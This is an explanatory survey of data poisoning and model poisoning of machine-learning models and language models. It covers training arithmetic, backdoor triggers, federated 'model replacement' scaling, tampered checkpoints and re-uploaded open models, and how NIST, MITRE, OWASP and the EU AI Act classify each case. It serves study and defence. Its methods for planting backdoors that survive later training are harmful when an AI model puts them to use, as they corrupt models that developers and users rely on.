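# Data poisoning during training and model poisoning after training: how they differ and where they overlap

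## How training sets a model's weights, and what it means to poison one

A poisoning attack corrupts an AI model so that it misbehaves later, when people use it. Other attacks leave the model unchanged and feed it a misleading input. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006. Its target was software that learned to recognise computer worms. Since then, researchers have poisoned spam filters, image classifiers and the large language models behind chatbots.

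Data poisoning means adding or altering some of the examples a model learns from, so that whoever trains on them gets a corrupted model. Model poisoning means changing the weights, or internal numbers, of a model that has already been trained, or giving someone a model changed in this way. Official definitions of the two terms vary. Both methods produce a poisoned model, one whose weights carry the attacker's intended effect. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 papers in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*. They accept that both methods lead to a poisoned model but hold that their techniques and implications "differ significantly".

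### Weights, loss and the gradient step

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of small calculating units called neurons, with connections between them. The strength of each connection is set by a number called a weight, or parameter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by over 100 experts, describes training as adjusting these strengths whenever the model makes mistakes. A checkpoint is a saved file of the weights, and anyone who has it and the layout of the network has a copy of the model.

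Training needs a score for mistakes, and that score is the loss. During its first training a language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that in fact came next. The gradient then gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. The training program moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

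new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the length of each step. According to the textbook chapter *Landscapes and Gradient Descent*, all the standard training methods repeat this step, whatever refinements they add. In practice, the program computes each gradient on a small random batch of examples because using the whole dataset for each step would take far too long.

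The training data enter the formula only through the gradient. A data poisoner changes the gradient in the steps that use the bad examples, and the developer's own training then updates the weights accordingly. Someone who can write to the checkpoint can change the weights directly, without needing a gradient.

### From raw data to a product

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 or 32 billion weights. The team published the data, code, training logs and intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can follow every stage. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest run, covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text. Two shorter runs followed, one on 100 billion tokens to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and one on 50 or 100 billion tokens to improve the handling of long documents.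 Fine-tuning came last, in several steps: training on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes much the same sequence for a newer open model, with a public checkpoint for every major stage.

Then the developer releases the model. Anyone can download the checkpoint if the release is open-weight. In a closed release, the model stays on the developer's machines and users send queries to it. Deployment puts the model into a product, and developers often keep fine-tuning it afterwards. Different companies sometimes handle different stages, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, so a checkpoint may pass through several companies before it reaches a user.

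### Who can reach the data, and who can reach the checkpoint

Outside attackers mostly have access to a model through its training data. Pretraining text comes largely from the open web, and some publishers distribute a dataset only as a list of web addresses. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on such a list and replace their content before the developer downloads it. Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, but developers sometimes gather them from large numbers of people, any of whom could be hostile.

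It is debatable which of these two stages is easier to poison. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) argues that fine-tuning is, because much less bad data can sway the model there. Poison planted early also has to survive later training, and *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) argues that the late stages, which fit a model to human preferences, can dilute or cancel it.

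Some companies also let customers fine-tune a closed model through an online interface. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) treats these interfaces as a separate entry point for attackers. They fall between the two routes because the customer supplies only data but gets a model with changed weights. Vassilev and colleagues count this access as control over the model.

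An insider at the developer can reach nearly everything, including the data, labels, training code, and the checkpoints saved between stages. If the insider alters a checkpoint after pretraining, every later stage trains on top of the change, but if they alter the model just before release, it isn't trained again until someone downstream fine-tunes it.

Suppliers sell or give away datasets, pretrained models, software libraries and computing time. A company that builds on someone else's pretrained model trusts weights it did not train. Anyone can become a supplier by downloading an open-weight model and editing it, but the edit affects only a private copy until other people start using that copy. Library authors can also interfere with training without touching the dataset or the finished file. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack that lowers accuracy on chosen classes by manipulating the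 random numbers used in training.

### What attackers want, and how researchers score it

The crudest aim is general degradation, which makes the model worse at everything. Developers usually notice because the ordinary performance figures drop. A targeted error makes the model go wrong on a few inputs that the attacker picked in advance, while it works normally on the rest. (Fendley and colleagues instead use "targeted" for attacks that force one chosen wrong answer, whatever the input.) A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. In the first backdoor attack on image classifiers, in 2017, researchers put a small patch on some training images and relabelled them as a class they had chosen. The trained model then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Early attacks on text models used a meaningless string such as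 "cf" as the trigger. Both data poisoning and model poisoning can serve any of these aims.

Attack success rate is the share of triggered or targeted test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Fendley and colleagues define it as an average score, where each test input scores 1 for success, 0 for failure, or something in between when success is a matter of degree, such as how insulting a reply is. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the poisoned model still gets right. For models that write text, other quality scores replace clean accuracy. Judging an attack requires both measures. A classifier that calls every film review positive has a perfect attack success rate for an attacker who wants "positive", but its clean accuracy on a balanced test is only 50%, which makes the fault obvious.

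Poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the training data. One attack tested in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* put triggers into 20 of 440 fine-tuning samples, a rate of 4.5%. The same rate in the pretraining data of Olmo 3 would come to more than 260 billion tokens, so we can infer little about the effort an attack takes from its rate without also knowing the number of poisoned items. The measure hardly applies to changes made to a finished model. Fendley and colleagues suggest counting the share of training steps that the attacker controls, but an attacker who writes weights directly takes no training steps. Persistence is the attack success rate measured again after the model has undergone some change, usually more training on clean data.

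### One weight, ten records

In a simple example, a model has a single weight, w, and outputs w for every input. The developer trains it on ten records, using half the average squared difference between w and the records as the loss. The gradient is w minus the average of the records, so w stops changing when it equals that average. Nine records equal 1, and the tenth, which an attacker planted, equals 11, so the average is (9 × 1 + 11) / 10 = 2. Starting from 0 with a learning rate of 0.5, w goes to 1, 1.5, then 1.75, and the gap between w and 2 halves at each step until the computer rounds w to 2.

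An attacker with write access can get the same result without poisoning the training data, by opening a clean checkpoint and changing the weight from 1 to 2. The edited file is identical to the one produced by poisoned training, so no test of the model can show which method the attacker used.

The data poisoner's attack depends on the developer's choice of loss and the size of the dataset, neither of which matters to the attacker who types into the file. Squared error leads to the average and absolute error to the median, as the textbook section *Location Estimators* explains. The median of these ten records is 1, so if the developer had used absolute error, the one bad record would have achieved nothing, and the attacker would have needed more than half the records to force a 2. Fendley and colleagues note that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the victim's training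 procedure, and the attack in this example depends on that assumption. In a dataset of a thousand records, raising the average to 2 would take either one bad record of 1,001 or a hundred bad records of 11.

The two attacks also leave different traces. Data poisoning leaves the bad record in the stored data. An auditor who reruns the training gets 2, which matches the file, so the auditor has to notice the 11 and judge that it isn't an honest measurement. After a direct edit, the stored data are ten clean 1s and a rerun gives 1, but the file contains 2, so the recorded training run can't have produced it. These checks work only if the records are honest. If the attacker deletes the 11 after training, data poisoning will look exactly like a direct edit.

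Suppose the developer then trains further on clean data, all 1s. Each step multiplies the distance between w and 1 by (1 − learning rate). At a learning rate of 0.1, the weight goes from 2 to 1.9, then 1.81, and reaches about 1.35 after ten steps and 1.005 after fifty. Each step depends only on the current weight and the current data, so the result is the same however the weight came to be 2.

### Where the example misleads

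A model that gives the same answer to everything cannot have a backdoor, and that makes the return to 1 look more reassuring than it should. Add a second weight, b, that counts only when the input contains a trigger, so that the answer is w without the trigger and w + b with it. Train this model on the same ten records, with the trigger in the poisoned one alone. The loss reaches zero at w = 1 and b = 10. Every clean input now gets the right answer and every triggered one gets 11. Further training on clean data leaves b at 10 forever, because without the trigger b has no effect on the loss and its gradient is zero. (Many training programs also shrink all weights slightly at each step, which would wear b down in time.)

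According to *Landscapes and Gradient Descent*, each step near a minimum multiplies the distance to it along a given direction by 1 minus the learning rate times the curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends in that direction. In deep networks, the measured loss is almost flat in most directions, and a corruption that lies along a flat direction would fade slowly or hardly at all. Real networks probably fall between the one-weight and the two-weight model, since clean training can incidentally disturb a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues report that some backdoors in pretrained models survived fine-tuning and even safety training. They also report that in federated learning, where many participants send weight updates to a central server, most backdoors faded once the attacker stopped taking part.

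The files are also identical because the model is small. A large network can behave the same way under many different weight settings. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the file but not what the model computes, as Zhao (2025) illustrates in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. A layer of ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Chance during training also varies the weights. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) draws on a suite with ten separately trained models of each size, and treats a training recipe as producing a range of possible weights. So when data poisoning and a direct edit produce "the same" large model, this must mean that the two models behave the same, because their files will almost certainly differ.

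This also makes the auditor's rerun less conclusive. Vassilev and colleagues note that the randomness in training makes it hard to verify, so a mismatch between the file and the rerun doesn't prove tampering. The rerun is also expensive. Training and evaluating the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. Some legitimate weight changes also happen without a gradient step. For example, the Olmo 3 team merged the results of two parallel runs into one model during training.

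Finally, typing in a 2 is easy only because the model's single weight does only one thing. In the networks behind current language models, most neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts, although some respond to just one, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026). The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, so we can't claim that every weight serves many tasks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews methods that split a trained network's weights into components, only a few of which are needed for any one input. So far, these methods have done this only in models of up to about 100 million weights.

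An attacker with write access can set a model's weights to any values, but still has to find values that produce the wanted behaviour and preserve accuracy on clean inputs. Random changes will mostly break the model. One way to find the right values is to train the model further. TrojNN, an early attack that Vassilev and colleagues classify as model poisoning, derived a suitable trigger from a finished network and then retrained the network on outside data containing that trigger.

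## How standards, law and researchers define the two attacks

Vassilev and colleagues classify TrojNN as model poisoning. The attack relied on poisoned data, so someone who learned the terms from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, would probably call it data poisoning. Neither label is wrong, because no single definition is in general use and the official ones differ on where data poisoning ends and model poisoning begins. If one survey counts such attacks as data poisoning and another counts them as model poisoning, we can't compare their totals.

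### Control over data or control over weights

The NIST taxonomy distinguishes the two attacks by what the attacker controls, regardless of the attacker's goal. A data poisoner controls part of the training data and inserts or modifies samples, while a model poisoner controls the model and its parameters.

For predictive systems such as classifiers, Vassilev and colleagues list other attacker capabilities besides these two kinds of control: control of the source code, control of the inputs to the finished model, the ability to query the model, and the ability to choose the labels on poisoned examples. An attack can require several of these capabilities. For example, a backdoor attack through data requires control of some training data and, later, of an input that contains the trigger. For generative systems such as chatbots, the list omits source code and adds "resource control", which means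 control over documents or web pages that the model reads while it answers.

The taxonomy is less clear about timing. It classes both attacks as training-time attacks, but describes model poisoning as an attempt to "directly modify the trained ML model". This wording makes more sense when a model is trained more than once, as it is in the two settings where, according to Vassilev and colleagues, model poisoning is most common. In a supply-chain attack, the supplier has finished the model, but the company that fine-tunes it trains it further. In federated learning, each round produces a trained model, which is trained again in the next round.

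Neither setting covers an intruder who edits the final checkpoint the day before release. The intruder controls the parameters, but the attack has no training stage because nobody trains the model again. HITRUST, an American body that certifies information security, addresses this case directly in its draft entry *Model poisoning*. It opens much as NIST does, then adds that a trained model is often a file on a server. An attacker can alter or replace that file even if the developer vetted all the data and trained the model correctly.

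### Model poisoning inside federated learning

In federated learning, each participant (such as a phone or a hospital) receives the current shared model, trains it on local data and sends back the change in the weights. The server averages these changes and adds the result to the shared model. Here "model poisoning" means sending a false update during training, and the attacker does not need to alter the finished model. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers designed most model poisoning attacks for this setting, so a paper on "model poisoning" may have little to do with the altered model downloads that concern security teams.

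Bagdasaryan and colleagues published the best-known version in 2018, in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, and called it model replacement. The arithmetic is short. If n participants send updates and the server takes a plain average, then

new shared weights = old shared weights + (sum of the n updates) / n

An attacker who wants the shared weights to become X sends this update:

n × (X − old shared weights)

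The server divides it by n, which leaves exactly the change the attacker wanted. The other participants' updates are also included, but once training has nearly converged they are small and partly cancel out, so the new shared model is close to X.

In the earlier one-weight model, 100 participants share a weight of 1, and an attacker wants to change it to 2. The server divides each update by 100, so an ordinary update of +1 would move the weight only to 1.01. If the attacker multiplies that update by 100 and sends +100, it alone moves the weight to 2 in a single round. If the other 99 participants each send +0.02, they add 1.98 / 100, or about 0.02, and the weight becomes about 2.02. An attacker who could predict their updates could subtract them and reach exactly 2.

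In the 2018 attack, X came from poisoned data. The attacker trained a local copy of the model on backdoored examples and then scaled up the resulting change. A participant who poisons local data but runs the official training program faithfully does not scale the change, so the server dilutes the update like any other. In this setting, the two attacks can start from the same examples and the same place in the network, but the model poisoner gets up to 100 times the effect by adding one multiplication.

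That advantage depends on a server that accepts updates of any size. If the server capped each update at 1, the attacker could again move the weight by only 0.01 per round. Vassilev and colleagues report that attacks meant to degrade the whole model usually need a large share of the participants. With a plain average, a single huge update would wreck the model, so attackers presumably need more participants because servers filter out suspicious updates.

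Replacing the model once doesn't make the change last either, because honest participants keep training it in later rounds. According to Vassilev and colleagues, a backdoor lasts longer if the attacker puts it in the weights that the rest of the training uses least. The weight b in the two-weight example was an extreme case of this.

### The catalogues that security teams use

MITRE, an American non-profit, splits the subject into two entries in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. *Poison Training Data* covers changes to a dataset or its labels. *Poison AI Model* covers changes to a model's weights, whether the attacker writes to them directly, trains the model on poisoned data, fine-tunes it further, or interferes with its training in some other way. Poisoned data therefore appears in both entries, as the thing the attacker changes in the first and as a means of changing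 the weights in the second.

Whether a single attack belongs under both entries depends on who runs the training. On a strict reading of the second entry, *Poison AI Model*, the adversary runs it, so someone who plants bad web pages and waits for a developer to collect them has only poisoned training data. On a looser reading, the developer's training run also counts, and almost every successful data poisoning attack is also an attack on the model. The catalogue's structure supports the strict reading, because *Poison AI Model* sits under MITRE's broader heading *Manipulate AI Model*, which concerns adversaries who "directly manipulate" a model. That heading also covers changes to a model's architecture and malware that runs when someone loads the file, either of which can leave every weight unchanged.

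OWASP keeps a list of the ten main risks to applications built on language models. The fourth entry in the 2025 edition, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, names both attacks but defines only data poisoning. It defines this as manipulating pretraining data, fine-tuning data or "embedding data" (text converted into lists of numbers, usually so that a program can search it) to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors or biases. The entry comes closest to defining model poisoning when it warns that models from shared repositories carry risks "beyond data poisoning". Its example is malware hidden in the model file, which attacks the computer that loads it. The category also includes accidents, since one of the entry's examples is users unknowingly feeding confidential information into a system.

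OWASP replaced this list with a new edition on August 4, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The security company Invicti reports that the entry kept its title, dropped from fourth to fifth place and absorbed a risk called fine-tuning subversion.

A longer OWASP guide, the AI Exchange, is more precise. OWASP's *Development-time threats* uses "broad model poisoning" as an umbrella for any manipulation of the development process or the supply chain that alters a model's behaviour. Under it come:

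- data poisoning, which includes tampering with data that a model only reads in its prompt;
- development-environment model poisoning, where the attacker changes the parameters, or the code, configuration or libraries that help produce them;
- supply-chain model poisoning, where the victim takes in a trained model that an attacker has manipulated.

These categories overlap. A supplier's model may be corrupt because someone poisoned the supplier's data, and the guide gives that case as an example of data poisoning but also allows for it under supply-chain model poisoning. The supply-chain category seems to be separate because a company that receives a finished model can't go back and protect the supplier's weights, so it needs different precautions from a company that trains its own. This division is sensible in a manual for defenders but less useful for deciding whether two corrupted models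 differ, because the same weights could fall into any of the three categories. The guide also excludes accidents, treating false information that nobody planted as a data quality problem rather than a security one.

People agree much more about how to define data poisoning than model poisoning. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* defines data poisoning as manipulating training data to alter the behaviour of models trained on it, whether the attacker targets the dataset or the sources that feed it. This is consistent with NIST's definition and, apart from its additions, with OWASP's. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sorts the causes of unintended changes in a model's output by whether they act on the model, its inputs or its training data. This is close to NIST's division by control, but it also covers causes that involve no attacker.

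### Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act

Unlike NIST's taxonomy, which is voluntary guidance, the European Union's AI Act is binding law. It has the narrowest definition of model poisoning. Article 15(5), which covers high-risk AI systems, calls for measures, where appropriate, against attacks on the training data set ("data poisoning") and on "pre-trained components used in training" ("model poisoning").

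Taken literally, the second phrase covers only components that are already trained and that the developer then uses in further training. It applies when a company downloads an altered language model and fine-tunes it. It does not apply if the company puts the same model into a product without further training, although users get the same corrupted behaviour. It also does not apply when an insider edits the weights after the last training run.

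This gap probably makes little practical difference. The bracketed terms are examples in a list that also includes "model flaws", and the paragraph opens with a general duty to resist unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. That duty would seem to cover an outsider who edits a checkpoint. It is less clear whether it covers an insider, because an employee with legitimate access to the server may not count as an unauthorised third party.

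Recital 76 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, divides attacks differently again. It links data poisoning to training data, but its examples of attacks on trained models are adversarial inputs and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training set), neither of which changes the model. The recital doesn't name model poisoning. An altered checkpoint fits best under its general mention of a system's digital assets and the computers the system runs on.

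Nobody has to comply with Article 15 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, sets two start dates for the high-risk rules. They apply from December 2, 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if the design stays the same.

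### When, what and with what result

The definitions disagree about when the attack happens, what the attacker touches and what comes out of it.

Timing separates the two attacks poorly. NIST places both in the training stage. The AI Exchange allows model poisoning at the supplier, during development or while the system is running. Article 15(5) restricts model poisoning to components that have already been trained but will be trained further. In federated learning, model poisoning normally happens during training. Most of the disagreement arises because companies start their own training from models that other companies have finished. "After training" is therefore meaningful only when we know whose training is meant and whether anyone will train the model again.

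Most of the definitions separate the two attacks by what the attacker changes, which is a better dividing line. The distinction is clear when an attacker changes only data or only weights. But an attacker can also change the training code, the architecture, the program that loads the model or the documents the model uses, and each body classifies these cases differently. OWASP's AI Exchange puts code under model poisoning and prompt documents under data poisoning, which extends both terms beyond their usual meanings.

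MITRE puts the most emphasis on the result. Its *Poison AI Model* entry covers several methods because they all end in a changed model. This suits a tester who has only the model file and wants to know how the model behaves, but it doesn't help an investigator find where the corruption entered. These definitions don't cover whether training on poisoned data can produce every set of weights that someone could write by editing the model directly, which is a mathematical question.

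It also helps to ask who runs the training that corrupts the model. The attack is data poisoning if the victim runs the training on data the attacker has influenced, and model poisoning if the attacker runs it and passes on the weights, even though bad data shaped those weights. This rule classifies TrojNN as NIST does and matches the strict reading of MITRE's entry. The distinction also matters in practice, because a victim who ran the training has, or once had, the bad examples in storage, while a victim who received only the weights may never see them.

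### What each attacker needs

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers into three broad levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's structure. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most send queries. Grey-box attackers fall in between and may know the weights but not the data, or the structure but not the weights. A data poisoner without access to the target can design poisoned examples on a substitute model and hope that they also work on the real one. Mislabeling examples is simpler and requires hardly any knowledge, but the attacker may have to mislabel a large share of the dataset to degrade the model. A backdoor typically takes more poisoned examples if the attacker can't choose the labels.

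The table applies these distinctions to the attackers who come up most often. The cost entries are rough because costs vary widely with the target.

| Attacker | Access | Knowledge | Timing | Main cost | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of poisoned web pages | Pages or domains that a developer may collect | Usually nothing about the model | Before pretraining | Cheap per page, with no guarantee that anyone trains on it | The developer and later users |
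| Contributor to a fine-tuning dataset | Some examples, sometimes their labels | The task and the expected format | Before fine-tuning | Writing examples that pass review | The company fine-tuning the model, and its users |
| Participant in federated learning | Its own updates | The current shared weights | During training, in every round it joins | One device's computing, or many devices if the server filters updates | Everyone who receives the shared model |
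| Author of a training library | Code that runs inside other people's training | Part of the training set-up | During training | Getting developers to install the code | Every developer who trains with it |
| Hostile customer of a fine-tuning service | Its own training data, but no sight of the weights | The service's documentation and the model's answers | After the base model's release | The service's fee | People who use, or suffer from, the customer's version |
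| Supplier of an altered open model | A full copy of the weights | Weights and structure, often not the original data | After release | Finding a change that works, then getting others to use the copy | Companies that download the copy, and their users |
| Insider or intruder with write access | The developer's own checkpoint | Possibly everything | Between training stages or just before release | Getting in, and the risk of discovery | The developer and all users |

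Different attackers face their main difficulty at different points. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker with limited funds could control a fraction of the public datasets used in training, but someone who publishes poisoned pages can't tell whether a developer will keep them, filter them out or dilute them with other data. A supplier can test an altered model as often as necessary before uploading it, but then has to persuade people to use it. An insider with write access to a developer's checkpoint has neither problem, so that access is much more valuable to an attacker than the same skills without it.

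The knowledge column also shows that an attacker can poison a model without seeing its weights. A fine-tuning customer, for example, changes weights that stay hidden on the provider's machines. By contrast, a federated participant who poisons only local data still receives a full copy of the shared model every round, which would help in designing the bad examples.

### Borderline cases

The next table applies four of the definitions to cases that aren't clearly data poisoning or model poisoning. Some classifications come from examples in the documents, and the rest follow from the documents' wording.

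| Case | Vassilev and colleagues | MITRE | OWASP's AI Exchange | EU Artificial Intelligence Act, Article 15(5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker fine-tunes a released model on poisoned data and uploads it again | Model poisoning | Poison AI Model | Supply-chain model poisoning | Model poisoning if the recipient trains it further, otherwise unnamed |
| Outsider slips bad examples into the data an honest customer sends to a fine-tuning service | Data poisoning | Poison Training Data | Data poisoning | Data poisoning |
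| Fine-tuning service returns a corrupted model | Model poisoning | Poison AI Model | Supply-chain model poisoning | Unnamed, unless the customer trains it further |
| Users feed bad examples to a system that keeps learning | Data poisoning | Poison Training Data | Data poisoning | Data poisoning |
| Attacker tampers with the training code | Model poisoning, through control of source code | Poison AI Model | Development-environment model poisoning | Unnamed |
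| Attacker plants documents that a model retrieves while answering | Indirect prompt injection, through resource control | Neither entry | Data poisoning | Closest to inputs designed to cause a mistake |

The re-uploaded model is the most important of these, because anyone can make one. The attacker builds a poisoned dataset, trains on it and then publishes only the weights. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, describes this attack and lists it under model supply chain risks, separately from data supply chain risks. Under a literal reading of OWASP's 2025 entry, it would be data poisoning, since the attacker manipulated fine-tuning data to introduce a backdoor. Model poisoning seems the better name, because the people who download the model never handle the dataset, so checking their own training data won't help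 them.

"A poisoned fine-tuning service" can mean at least three things. An outsider may have corrupted an honest customer's examples, which is ordinary data poisoning on rented machines. The service may be hostile or compromised, which puts the customer in the same position as a company that downloads a bad model. Or the customer may be the attacker. This last case is hard to classify because the service runs the training but doesn't end up relying on the corrupted model. Vassilev and colleagues have a separate term, fine-tuning circumvention, for attacks that use control over a model to remove its refusals of harmful requests. Article 15(5) also fits this case poorly. If the customer builds a high-risk system on the result, the attacker and the provider with the legal duty are the same company, so there is no third party.

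There is less disagreement about attacks on systems that keep learning after release. The attacker supplies examples and the developer's own program learns from them, as in data poisoning, although anyone who separates the two attacks by date would have to call this model poisoning because it happens after training. The AI Exchange describes fake accounts that post positive reviews so that a shop's system recommends certain products more often. Vassilev and colleagues discuss real attacks of this kind on a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service, all of which relied on the model being updated after release.

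Tampered training code is harder to classify, because it corrupts neither the data nor a finished model. In the formula for the gradient step, the old weights and the training examples are genuine, but the code computes the wrong update from them. If model poisoning means changing the weights of a finished model, tampering with the code is a third way to poison a model. It would also pass both checks by the auditor in the one-weight example, because the data are clean and a rerun with the same tampered code gives the same corrupted weights. To detect it, the auditor would have to inspect the code or rerun the training with an independent copy of it. NIST, MITRE and the AI Exchange nevertheless all classify tampered code as model poisoning, perhaps because their only other category is data poisoning.

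Retrieval documents raise the question of whether an attack has to change the model to count as poisoning. Many chatbots search a collection of documents for each question and paste the best matches into the prompt. An attacker who plants a false document there can change the answers without changing any weights. OWASP's AI Exchange argues that such a collection effectively does the same job as training data, because it controls what the model does, and therefore needs the same protection. This is reasonable advice for protecting files, but the two attacks call for different repairs. Once the developer deletes the false document and any stored copies, it no longer affects new answers. Deleting a poisoned training example doesn't change the trained weights, so the developer still has to retrain the model, repair it or go back to an earlier checkpoint.

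## Theory: which weights poisoned data can produce

A data poisoner can only produce weights that the developer's own training converges to on the clean and poisoned data combined, while an intruder who edits the checkpoint doesn't have this limit. For simple models, researchers can say fairly exactly which weights poisoning can reach and how much poison that takes, but for deep networks they have only partial conditions and some experiments.

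### Steering a simple model to a chosen target

The theory is most complete for models with a convex loss. A convex loss is shaped like a single bowl, so training moves toward the bottom wherever it starts. Linear regression and two common classifiers, logistic regression and the support vector machine, all have convex losses.

*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) splits the attack on these models into two steps. The attacker first picks target weights, much as a direct editor would, and then looks for data that will lead the developer's training to them. The attacker chooses this data one example at a time. Each time, the attacker trains a model on the clean data and the poison chosen so far, then searches for the input and label on which this model's loss exceeds the target's loss by the most. That example adds more to the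 current model's training loss than to the target's, so including it moves the next trained model closer to the target.

Suya and colleagues proved that the largest gap in loss between the poisoned model and the target model shrinks about as fast as log T / T, where T is the number of poisoned examples. The attack needs fewer examples when the target fits the clean data fairly well. The guarantee covers any target that training on some dataset could produce. It assumes the attacker knows all the clean data and the training procedure, and can add examples with any features and labels.

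They also proved a minimum number of poisoned examples needed to produce each target model. Training picks the weights with the lowest total loss, so if the attacker adds too few examples, whatever they are, some other model will have a lower total loss than the target. In one test, a support vector machine learned from 15,682 records to predict whether people had high incomes, and the target model misclassified one group of low earners. The attack added 1,866 poisoned records, equal to about 12% of the clean records, and cut accuracy on that group from 100% to 0.5%. No attack could have produced the same model with fewer than about 1,667. In a test on images of the digits 1 and 7, the attack used 1,737 poisoned images, but the proved minimum was 874, so an attack that needs fewer images may exist.

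These results show how an attacker can reach a given target, but not which target does the most damage for a fixed number of examples. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) studied the problem of finding the most damaging attack in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, with every feature restricted to the range from 0 to 1. Their attacks lowered performance on most of eight datasets, but even with an improved formulation it was hard to certify that no worse attack existed. The defender faces a similar difficulty when an attacker can only change labels. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) proved in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* that finding the smallest number of label changes that flips one prediction is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every large case.

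### When the gradients cancel

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, replaced the search for poisoned data with a condition on the target. Training stops where the average gradient is zero, so poisoned data can produce the target weights w if

(1 − λ) × clean gradient at w + λ × poisoned gradient at w = 0

Here λ is the poison's share of the mixture, and the clean and poisoned gradients are each averaged over their own examples. The one-weight model trained on ten records meets this condition at w = 2. Each of the nine clean records has a value of 1 and gives a gradient of 2 − 1 = 1, while the planted record has a value of 11 and gives 2 − 11 = −9. These gradients cancel when weighted by 0.9 and 0.1. In a model whose loss isn't convex, the condition only guarantees that training would stay at w if it got there.

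Whether a target is reachable therefore depends on which gradients a poisoned example can produce. In least-squares regression, which includes the one-weight model, the gradient from one example is the prediction error times the input. If the attacker can choose any input and label, this gradient can be any vector, so any poisoning rate above zero can suffice. At low rates, the poisoned examples have to be extreme, like the single record of 1,001 among a thousand.

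Logistic regression is different. It computes a score from the inputs and the weights and turns the score into a probability. Let t be the target model's score for an example, counted as positive when the target model agrees with the example's label. The inner product of the example's gradient with the target weights (multiply matching entries, then add) is

−t / (1 + e^t)

This never falls below about −0.28, which it reaches when t is about 1.28 and the target model gives the label a probability of roughly 78%. If t is much larger, that probability is so close to 1 that the example produces hardly any gradient. If t is close to zero, the gradient is sizeable but has only a small component along the target weights. Making the example more extreme therefore can't push the value below this limit.

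The clean data usually push the other way. A harmful target gets many clean examples confidently wrong, and this makes the inner product of the clean gradient with the target weights positive. Suppose it is 0.14. Each poisoned example can offset at most 0.28, so the attacker needs

poisoned examples / clean examples = 0.14 / 0.28 = 0.5

With 10,000 clean examples, that means 5,000 poisoned ones, a third of the mixture. The weighted terms then cancel, since 2/3 × 0.14 equals 1/3 × 0.28. With fewer poisoned examples, no dataset can lead training to those weights. If the clean inner product is negative, there is no threshold, and any poisoning rate above zero can work. Lu and colleagues note that limits on the inputs, such as a fixed range of pixel values, can only make a target harder to reach.

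In *The poison of dimensionality*, Hoang (2024) states that a single unrestricted example can also steer logistic regression to any target. This contradicts the threshold, which is correct. Hoang's proof uses a formula that is meant to give an example with any desired gradient, but the formula fails for logistic regression. For a model with a single weight equal to 1 and a desired gradient of −1, it gives an example whose gradient is about −0.09.

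The one-example attack does work for linear regression. A developer can defend against it by replacing the average of the gradients with their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, so that one huge gradient no longer decides the result. Hoang's main theorem shows that this defence can fail when a model has very many weights. If H honest examples point in random directions and the attacker adds P poisoned ones, then with about 169 × (H/P)² weights or more, the attacker can almost always make any target a resting point for training. At 1% poison, that is roughly 1.7 million weights. In a model that large, the honest gradients are nearly unrelated and largely cancel one another, while the poisoned examples all fit the target. The poisoned inputs can look like ordinary ones, because only their labels need to come from the target model. The theorem doesn't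 show that training will reach the resting point.

### Direct and data attacks on the same image classifiers

Lu and colleagues also measured how far data attacks fall short of direct weight changes in practice. For the direct attack, they computed new weights that raise the loss and wrote them into the model, capping the size of the change relative to the original weights. For the data attack, they used TGDA, a leading method from 2022, and added poison equal to 3% of the clean data.

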